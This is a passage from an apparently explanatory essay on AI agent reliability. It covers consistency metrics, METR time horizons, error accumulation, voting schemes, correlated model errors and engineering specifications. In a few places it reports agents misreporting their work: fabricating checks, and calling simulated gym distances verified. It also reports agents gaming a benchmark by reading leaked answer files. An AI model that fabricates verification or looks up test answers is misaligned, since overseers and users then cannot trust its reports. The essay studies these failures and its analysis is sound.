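The framework departs from the classical engineering definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. To calculate that probability, engineers need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will work in. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these is settled for agents, and they call their metrics a working substitute. They also accept that some uses call for different priorities. A brainstorming tool, for example, would not be much use if it were so consistent that it produced the same ideas every time.

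### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where agents change bookings and issue refunds, and checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

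Each agent ran every task five times. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o reworded each task in five ways, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users. The test software also made tool calls fail with a probability of 20% and changed field names and data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also read the records of the runs and judged how serious any violations were.

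The temperature was zero where the provider allowed it, so the variation between those runs came from sources such as the rounding differences Horace He described. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Their runs may also include random sampling, which makes it harder to compare their consistency with that of other models.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, averaged over both benchmarks. In late November 2026 it still covered only the 15 models in the paper. These four agents show the spread:

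| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Prompt robustness | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% (highest) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 (highest) | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 16.7% (lowest) | 0.69 (lowest) | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's narrow set of actions makes consistent behaviour easier.

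They describe outcome consistency as low for all models. The tracker's scores run from 0.55 to 0.87, which means, after correction for the small number of runs, that two attempts at the same task end differently 8% to 28% of the time. The least accurate agent scores 0.80, mostly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. Agents are better at repeating the same types of action (0.77 to 0.90) than at repeating them in the same order (0.58 to 0.78). The money and time they use vary a good deal from run to run, especially on GAIA.

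Most agents coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but this may be due more to an easy test than to robust agents. In the paper's procedure, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. If this works as written, only about a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reach the agent, or roughly 2% of all calls. An agent working for a shop whose order database goes down for an hour would face much harder conditions.

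Rewording caused more trouble, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Most of the newest models handled it well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can start with the wrong web search. The metric probably understates the problem because it compares two averages. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the score is still a perfect 1. The test by Dong and colleagues, which required a model to pass all ten versions of a prompt, would catch these failures.

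Calibration has improved in recent models, above all in Claude, although nearly all agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination has improved less. It stagnated or got worse on GAIA, and although it generally rose on τ-bench, it started so low that most models' confidence ratings were still no better than chance at identifying failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With most of these models, a shop would gain little by letting the agent handle the refunds it was sure about and sending the rest to staff.

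Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most capable model from each company had the best compliance. In customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. But nine of the 15 agents in the tracker have a harm score below 0.5, which means that their violations were worse than "medium" on average.

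### How solid the scores are

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and with only 26 airline tasks, each one counts for almost 4% of the result. Each task had a time limit of five or ten minutes, so the study provides little evidence about jobs that last hours. The research group METR has a separate measure for those, called the time horizon.

Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness for each benchmark, and a different one might have produced different results. *HAL*, the same group's leaderboard for agents at Princeton University, reports that the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, did far better on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, when it ran in Claude Code instead of the harness the group had been using. After correcting some grading errors by hand, the group declared the benchmark solved.

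The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which may be unreliable. Errors in an answer key distort the other scores. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the team removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, calibration improved more than any other score.

The team also corrected its main consistency formula after four readers pointed out a mistake. The earlier version divided one estimate of the variation between runs by another that was always smaller unless the runs agreed. Any task with mixed results therefore scored zero, so the formula measured the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. Under the corrected formula, a task with four successes out of five scores 0.36. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's article on the first draft, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, figures that are not comparable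 with the present ones.

The revision also closed several leaks in the GAIA test. Agents had been able to open a file containing the answers, and some had looked them up on websites that host copies of the benchmark.

Some of the detailed findings no longer held after these changes. Kahn (2026) reported from the draft, in the *Fortune* article *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one-seventh as fast in customer service. In the final paper, customer service shows the larger gains. Both versions find that reliability rises more slowly than accuracy, but the exact rates are too uncertain to rely on.

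### Does reliability follow capability?

If the only problem is that today's models make too many mistakes, better models may solve it without any special work on reliability. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence in every answer. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect accuracy but say it doesn't apply in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

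The argument is stronger than they allow, because high accuracy constrains some of their scores well before it reaches 100%. An agent with an average accuracy of *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², however its failures are spread over the tasks. This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but it is 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Accuracy also affects the Brier score. An agent that reports complete certainty every time has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent looks more predictable just by making fewer mistakes.

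In the published scores for the 15 agents on Princeton University's tracker, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92. On average, reliability is 0.026 higher for every ten percentage points of accuracy, and roughly three-quarters of that increase comes from the Brier score. So reliability has been rising with capability, but more slowly, partly because an agent with 17% accuracy already has a reliability score of 0.69 and has much less room to improve on reliability than on accuracy.

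The stronger part of the reply is that agents with nearly the same accuracy can differ in reliability. The tracker has one agent with an accuracy of 50.3% and another with 49.9%. The first copes better with rewording (0.96 against 0.87), but the second is more consistent (0.67 against 0.55). A shop choosing between them would want to know this and couldn't learn it from their accuracy. Discrimination also differs widely among the best agents. The most accurate one, at 80.0%, scores 0.54, close to chance, while an agent at 74.6% scores 0.75. If the shop has staff to review doubtful cases, the less accurate agent may well serve it better.

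Rabanser and colleagues add that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, so accuracy will stay far from perfect for the foreseeable future. In the latest results on Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a set of 122 long professional tasks, the best agent passes only 45.9%, and one built on GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%.

For a deployer, though, this is weak evidence about whether agents can do a particular job. Researchers choose new benchmarks because models fail them, so we should expect low scores on the newest ones however good the models become. The shop's refund requests do not get harder each year, and if agents reach 99.9% accuracy on them, it doesn't matter to the shop that they still fail half of some other test. Saturated benchmarks weaken the reply to that extent, but they don't prove 99.9% accuracy. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, in which an agent with 99% accuracy would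 fail about once and an agent with 99.9% accuracy would most likely not fail at all, a difference too small to tell them apart reliably.

Rabanser and colleagues put the accuracy threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. For a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a year, 99% accuracy means 100 wrong decisions a year, 99.9% means ten, and 99.999% means one every ten years. The shop could probably tolerate ten a year, unless one of them involved a very large sum.

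They also calculate that agents would be perfectly reliable within three years if the trend in their scores continued in a straight line. They reject this projection because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, and so on for each further nine. That expectation is reasonable, but they do not derive it from their data. Their disagreement with people who expect greater capability to solve the problem is largely about how hard each extra nine will be.

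On the evidence so far, more capable agents are better calibrated and break fewer rules, but they have improved much less at recognising which of their own answers are wrong. Greater capability also doesn't guarantee less severe failures, because accuracy scores give every failure the same weight.

### The claim that larger models are less reliable

Some researchers have argued that making models more capable makes them less reliable. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues made the best-known case in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested models on reworded prompts and on tasks of varying difficulty for people, and found that larger models were more capable but also gave wrong answers with confidence.

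That warning was important for the models of the time but is now mostly of historical interest. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their explanation is that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Some of the consistency of weak models also comes from failing every time, as the tracker's least accurate agent does.

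*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) revived the claim in a different form, about errors within a single long answer. Chakrabarti asked models for long factual texts, such as biographies, split the texts into separate claims and had Claude check each claim on the web. He then compared the error rates at the start and end of the answers. On one set of prompts, the smallest model in the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion weights, began with 63% of its claims unsupported, and this rate rose by a relative 14% by the end. The largest, with 32 billion weights, began at 11%, but its rate rose by a relative 153%.

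The 153% rise is less alarming than it sounds because it starts from a low base. The large model ends at roughly 28% and the small one at roughly 72%. Over the whole answer, evidence supported 75% of the large model's claims and 37% of the small model's, so the large model is the better choice for a factual text.

Chakrabarti also measured how often one unsupported claim follows another. In the 0.6-billion-weight model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be wrong after an error as after a correct claim. In an 8-billion-weight model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Here too, the larger model did better in absolute terms, with its next claim after an error wrong about 50% of the time, compared with about 80% for the smaller model.

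Chakrabarti's explanation is that a model sometimes picks a wrong word by chance and then has to continue from it. Its uncertainty jumps at the mistake but falls by half within one token, because the next words follow smoothly from the wrong one. A stronger model reading the same text disagrees for longer. Chakrabarti tested this by using a stronger model to steer the weaker one away from its riskiest word choices after an error, and the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74% across six models. The experiment supports his explanation, but the method isn't a practical remedy, since anyone with the stronger model could use it to write the answer.

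If the same thing happens in agents, it would help explain why their confidence ratings are so poor at identifying failures, because by the end of a task a wrong step may be as plausible to the model as a right one. But Chakrabarti tested long factual texts in English, not agents, and his 11 models had at most 32 billion weights each, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3 had in 2020.

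## How errors accumulate over long tasks

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong than a short one. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task is

*p*ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. To complete the 1,000-step task 99% of the time, it would need to get about 99.999% of steps right.

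Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this argument to tokens in lectures from 2023 onwards. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign of the models.

The formula sets no lower limit on *e*, so it doesn't rule out long tasks. Halving the error rate lets an agent do tasks about twice as long with the same chance of success. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and gets the right answer 90% of the time already makes only about one fatal mistake per 95,000 tokens.

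LeCun's argument also assumes that every step matters, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. Most tokens in an answer could change without making it wrong, and so could many of an agent's actions. In the Alex Turner run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent took 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. If only five of an agent's 100 steps can ruin a refund, 99% accuracy per step gives a 95% chance of success.

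Mistakes often cluster in a few tasks, so an agent completes more tasks than it would if they were independent. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 1% of steps on average, but all of them fall in a tenth of its tasks, where it gets 10% of the steps wrong. It then completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with the 37% predicted by the formula. But mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely, as Chakrabarti found in long factual texts. Accuracy may also fall as the context grows. The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* cites LOCA-Bench, a test on which Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks with 8,000 tokens of context and 14.7% with 256,000. Accuracy measured on short tasks may therefore overstate accuracy in the later steps of long ones.

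Agents can complete long tasks much more reliably if they correct their own mistakes. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but catches and corrects nine in ten of those mistakes, it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. Agents have already made some progress at this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 with those of a later model. The earlier model tended to repeat actions that had failed, while the later one adapted to its mistakes much better. Agents still struggled when the environment gave them no clear feedback.

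### A half-life for agents

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It runs each agent on a suite of mostly software tasks, fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different lengths, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These lengths are the agent's 50% and 80% time horizons. They describe how demanding the tasks are, and an agent that can do a task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would.

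Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple model of these results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, however far it has already got. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, calls this chance the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant, success falls by half with every additional half-life, just as a radioactive substance decays. An agent with a 50% horizon of *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

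*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Suppose the shop wants an agent to move its order records to a new database, a job that would take a programmer eight hours. An agent with a half-life of four hours would succeed 25% of the time, because the job lasts two half-lives. Ord's model has the same premises as *p*ⁿ, since it describes a task as a chain of subtasks that all have to succeed. Its advantage is that nobody has to decide what counts as a step.

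Under this model, the horizon at one success rate determines the horizon at any other. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32), the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the horizon by about a factor of ten.

Ord's model was tolerably accurate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time. From Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured figure was 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, the prediction was far off. METR's original suite put Opus's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

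### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Part of the discrepancy could be noise. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original suite. If the true value were 110 minutes, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which isn't far from 27.

Failures unrelated to task length could also explain it. Broken tasks, grading errors and misread instructions can spoil a five-minute task as easily as a five-hour one. If 16% of attempts failed for such reasons and the rest followed Ord's model, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR has not measured what share of attempts fail this way, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is possible. METR warns, however, that results at high success rates are more sensitive to broken tasks.

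The hazard rate may also fall as a task goes on, so that an agent that survives the early stages is likely to finish. Ord came round to this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

A *k* of 1 gives Ord's original model. The hazard rate falls during the task when *k* is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6 and had hardly changed as models improved. People had a *k* of about 0.37, so on very long tasks they do better than an agent with the same 50% horizon, and on very short tasks they do worse. A *k* of 0.48 would match both of Opus 4.5's horizons exactly, but its estimated *k* was close to the other agents', which puzzled Ord.

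The value of *k* matters most at the high success rates that businesses need. This table compares the two versions for a 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

| Success rate | Horizon if the hazard rate is constant | Horizon if it falls (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

No one can time a programmer on a task that takes a third of a second, so the last figure mainly shows how far the extrapolation has gone. A curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better than Ord's but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

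The same choice affects forecasts. METR estimates that for models released since 2023 the 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days. If that pace continued and the hazard rate were constant, the 99% horizon would reach any given length a little over two years after the 50% horizon did, and each further nine would take another 14 months. With a *k* of 0.6, the delay would be almost four years, and each further nine would take another two years. Both versions support Rabanser and colleagues' expectation that every nine is about as hard as the one before.

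### Hard tasks or late mistakes?

A falling curve may reflect differences between tasks more than what happens during them. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on the easy half of a set of tasks and 30 minutes on the hard half, with a constant hazard rate within each task. At a length of 1.5 hours, it completes 88% of the easy tasks and 12.5% of the hard ones, an average of 50%. At three hours, Ord's original model would predict 25%, but the agent completes 39%, because nearly all its successes now come from the easy tasks. Its 80% horizon is 20 minutes, while Ord's model predicts 29. Someone who saw only the averages would think that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

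Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no amount of data on average success rates can rule out a hazard rate that rises during a task. Human results are ambiguous too. METR's human testers completed about half of tasks that took 1.5 hours and over 20% of tasks that took 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. People may be better than agents at correcting early mistakes, but the slower decline could also come from combining results from people of different ability.

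Running each task twice can help show whether the hazard rate changes within tasks. If the rate is constant, two runs of a 1.5-hour task involve as much risk as one run of an equally difficult three-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run does. In the example with easy and hard tasks, both figures are 39%. A falling hazard rate makes success on both short runs less likely than success on the long run, and a rising rate makes it more likely.

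Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. METR's older data pointed to a rising rate for each of the five strongest models. The newer data pointed to a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people instead of estimating how long they would take.

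The result is weak evidence that hazard rates rise. The test assumes that two runs of the same task share only its difficulty. If a faulty server spoils both runs, the hazard rate can appear to rise when it doesn't. Tasks may also get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. To find out, researchers would need to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task. Still, Zhao's proof removes the main support for the idea that an agent becomes safer to leave alone after it has worked well for an hour.

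In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate at that length does not mean that the agent has an even chance on each task.

### What METR's horizons leave out

In METR's first paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5, the gap was almost elevenfold. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, these ratios put its 80% horizon between 1.5 and four hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite.

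The measurements had become very uncertain even before then. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from five to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR can't put an upper limit on a model's horizon without tasks that the model fails. The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

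METR does not publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and timing people accurately on those tasks would be hard. It expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at a similar pace to each other.

The tasks in METR's suite are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The people METR times have no previous knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new contractor could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time.

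In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new measurements. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

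Data from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam reports that the 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can score them. A company would learn more about how long its agent can work alone from a month of its own records than from METR's chart.

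### Where mistakes begin

Horizons show how often agents fail at long tasks but not when the fatal mistake happens. Wang and colleagues looked for that mistake in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A separate copy of the language model Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure. No person repeated this annotation for comparison, but people had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of those cases.

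In those 88 runs, the fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67% of the run. The most common faults, 42% of all 95, were wrong decisions by an agent that had the information it needed. Another 26% were fabrications, where an agent stated a fact it had never looked up or claimed to have made a check it hadn't.

The median fault came 18% of the way through a run. If mistakes were rare and equally likely at every point, it would fall halfway through, so this suggests that the early steps are riskier. But a failing agent often continues for a long time after its mistake, as the one that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner did. The extra steps lengthen the run, so the fault falls earlier as a share of the total.

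In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, though in 19 runs one acknowledged it and carried on. In one run, an agent that was supposed to check distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents and tools detected a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the false information. Typically, the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the false information that had caused the problem, so it soon got stuck again. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it.

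These figures make agents look worse at recovery than they are, because the researchers chose only runs that failed. An agent that made a mistake, noticed it and finished the job would not be in the sample. Even so, in most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the fault later than people had, the agent had corrected the mistake that people marked and failed because of a different one. Without successful runs for comparison, the study also can't show whether agents ignore evidence more often in runs that fail.

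The harness can be at fault. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the source data, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text search found these cases without any annotation. People had blamed the failure on another agent in 21 of them.

Many companies avoid giving agents long tasks. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a survey from early 2026 in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, and the person can stop any mistakes from affecting the next ten.

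### A million steps without a mistake

Splitting a task into small steps also lets software check each one before the next begins. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab took this to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). Their task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1).

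A model with an error rate of 0.2% per move would have almost no chance of completing that many moves without a mistake. The team gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. The software repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which the team had found were more likely to be wrong. The system completed all the moves without a mistake.

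If the model gives the right move with probability *p*, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes go to the same move, then the right move wins by a margin of *m* with probability

*p*ᵐ / (*p*ᵐ + (1 − *p*)ᵐ)

With a 0.2% error rate and a margin of three votes, a wrong move wins the vote about eight times in a billion, and the system has a 99% chance of completing the puzzle. With a 1% error rate, that chance falls to 34%, but raising the margin to four restores it to 99%. The necessary margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A margin of three requires at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total.

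This is a good answer to LeCun's claim that the problem requires a redesign of the model, since Meyerson and colleagues did not change the model. But Towers of Hanoi suits their method unusually well. People already know a rule that solves it, so the model did not have to plan. Each move depends only on the position and the previous move, both of which fit in a short prompt. All the moves are about equally easy. Software can count the votes because it can check whether two answers name the same move.

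The shop's database job has none of these advantages. The steps aren't known at the start, later ones depend on what earlier ones find, and two correct pieces of code may look completely different. Wang and colleagues found that many faults were in the plan, and voting on each step would only make the system follow a bad plan more accurately.

Voting also makes errors more likely on questions the model usually gets wrong. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time. Requiring a larger lead raises that percentage. Repeating the same model removes random mistakes but not systematic ones.

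### Mistakes that models share

To remove systematic mistakes, the shop could ask different models and go with the majority. Suppose three models each decide 10% of refunds wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, at least two models will be wrong about the same refund 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

Suppose three models are each wrong in 10% of cases, and the majority answer is used. Half of each model's error comes from a common cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in a returns policy that all three misread. In 5% of cases, then, they are all wrong together. In the remaining 95%, each has an independent error rate of 5.3%, so the majority is wrong in another 0.8% of all cases. The total is 5.8%, about twice the 2.8% that would result if all their mistakes were independent. Adding more models barely helps, because the common cause keeps the error rate from falling below 5%.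 Without it, eleven independent models would produce a wrong majority in only 0.03% of cases.

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers proposed having separate teams write several versions of a critical program and using the majority output, in the hope that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem from the same specification, and ran each version on a million random test cases.

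Even the worst version gave the right result about 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Shared failures were far more common than they would have been if the mistakes were independent. The students had worked separately, but they had all found the same parts of the problem difficult.

Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes,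 even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

Some of that agreement may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are marked as making the same mistake. Both studies also relied heavily on multiple-choice questions, where one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Refund agents that write their own reasoning have more ways to differ. Even so, more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, which makes voting less useful because those are the models a business would most like to combine.

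The shop can measure how much two models' mistakes overlap, instead of assuming it, by giving both models the same 1,000 past requests with known correct answers. If each gets 100 wrong and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about ten of the same requests. If half of each model's mistakes have a shared cause and the rest are independent, that number will be about 53.

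## Specifications and abstractions for language models

The shop can count the mistakes two models share only if it knows the correct decision on every request. Staff can agree on the answers to 1,000 old requests, but for requests that haven't arrived, they need a written description of what makes a decision correct. Engineers call this a specification, and use specifications to build on parts other people made.

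An engineering abstraction is a contract that lets a builder use a component without knowing how it works inside. The contract states what the component needs and what it delivers. A programmer who queries a database for last May's orders relies on such a contract.

### How contracts divide up a database

*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a query engine, the part of a database that answers questions. Suppose the shop asks for all orders over $100 from May. A parser turns the text of the query into a tree that shows its structure. An optimiser works out an efficient plan, such as finding May's orders first and then checking their prices. A third component carries out the plan on the stored data.

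Each component has a contract with its neighbours. The parser must produce trees in an agreed form. The optimiser may change how long a query takes but never its result. Separate teams can therefore build the components at the same time, or take a parser from an existing library.

The contracts also make it easier to find mistakes. If a query gives different results with and without the optimiser, the optimiser has a bug. If the engine returns the wrong orders, an engineer can inspect the tree, then the plan, then the output, and stop at the first one that breaks its contract. The company can also install a faster optimiser later without changing anything else.

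### The case for better specifications

Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, computer scientists at Berkeley who also co-founded the data company Databricks, think that systems built on language models lack contracts like these. Their argument has five steps:

1. Engineering advanced by assembling reliable systems from parts that people could make, test and replace separately. Early cars had hand-fitted doors, and later ones had interchangeable parts.
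2. This requires five properties. People must be able to check a system (verifiability), find and fix its faults (debuggability), divide it into parts (modularity) and use existing parts (reusability). The system must also be able to act without supervision (automated decision-making).
3. All five properties depend on clear specifications.
4. People specify tasks for language models in prompts, which are usually ambiguous and rarely explain how to check the answer.
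5. Better specifications are therefore the missing link between language models and engineering.

Stoica and colleagues distinguish a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to tell whether a result is correct. For ordinary software, a requirements document usually serves as the first and a set of tests as the second. Their examples show that a task can have one clear specification while the other is unclear.

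| Task | Is it clear what to do? | Can an average user check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Solve *x*³ − *x* = 0 | Yes | Yes, by putting the answer back into the equation |
| What is the longest river in the world? | Yes | No, someone who has to ask may accept "Mississippi" |
| How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris? | No, but the user can add what is missing | No |
| Write a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style | No, and no extra detail would settle it | No |

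The Venice question might concern a flight from Italy to France or a drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. Even the clearer examples are more complicated than the table suggests. The answer to the river question depends on where geographers place the sources of the Nile and the Amazon. A user can confirm by substitution that 1 solves the equation, but needs some algebra to notice that the answer "1" omits 0 and −1.

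The third step is weak. A clear specification lets people recognise a failure, but it doesn't make the component succeed. The instruction "at most 600 words" makes both the task and the check clear, yet Dong and colleagues found models that failed such instructions after tiny changes. Stoica and colleagues accept that an unambiguous prompt is of little use if the model can't follow it. A good specification therefore makes a component verifiable at once, but the other properties also require a model that meets its specification often enough.

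Their description of the industry is also out of date. In 2024 they wrote that nearly all generative AI applications relied on a human in the loop, but companies now let agents take several actions between human checks. Agents gained this independence partly through better models and harnesses, without a general solution to ambiguous prompts.

### Exact contracts for random components

A language model's randomness does not prevent it from having a precise contract. Stoica and colleagues point to the mathematics of queues. In the simplest model, customers arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* an hour, and one server can deal with an average of *μ* an hour. The theory then gives

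share of time the server is busy = *λ*/*μ*

average time a customer spends there = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

If eight customers arrive an hour and the server can handle ten, the server is busy 80% of the time and customers spend an average of half an hour waiting and being served. This specification is precise even though nobody can predict how long the next customer will take. Checking it requires statistics, because a single long wait doesn't show that the specification has been violated.

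The shop could write a similar contract for its refund agent, saying that on requests like last year's, at most 1% of decisions are wrong. Engineers can combine such contracts. Suppose one model summarises customers' letters and gets at most 1% of them wrong, and a second model decides refunds from the summaries and gets at most 1% of those decisions wrong. Then at most 2% of refund decisions are wrong, whether or not the two models' mistakes are independent.

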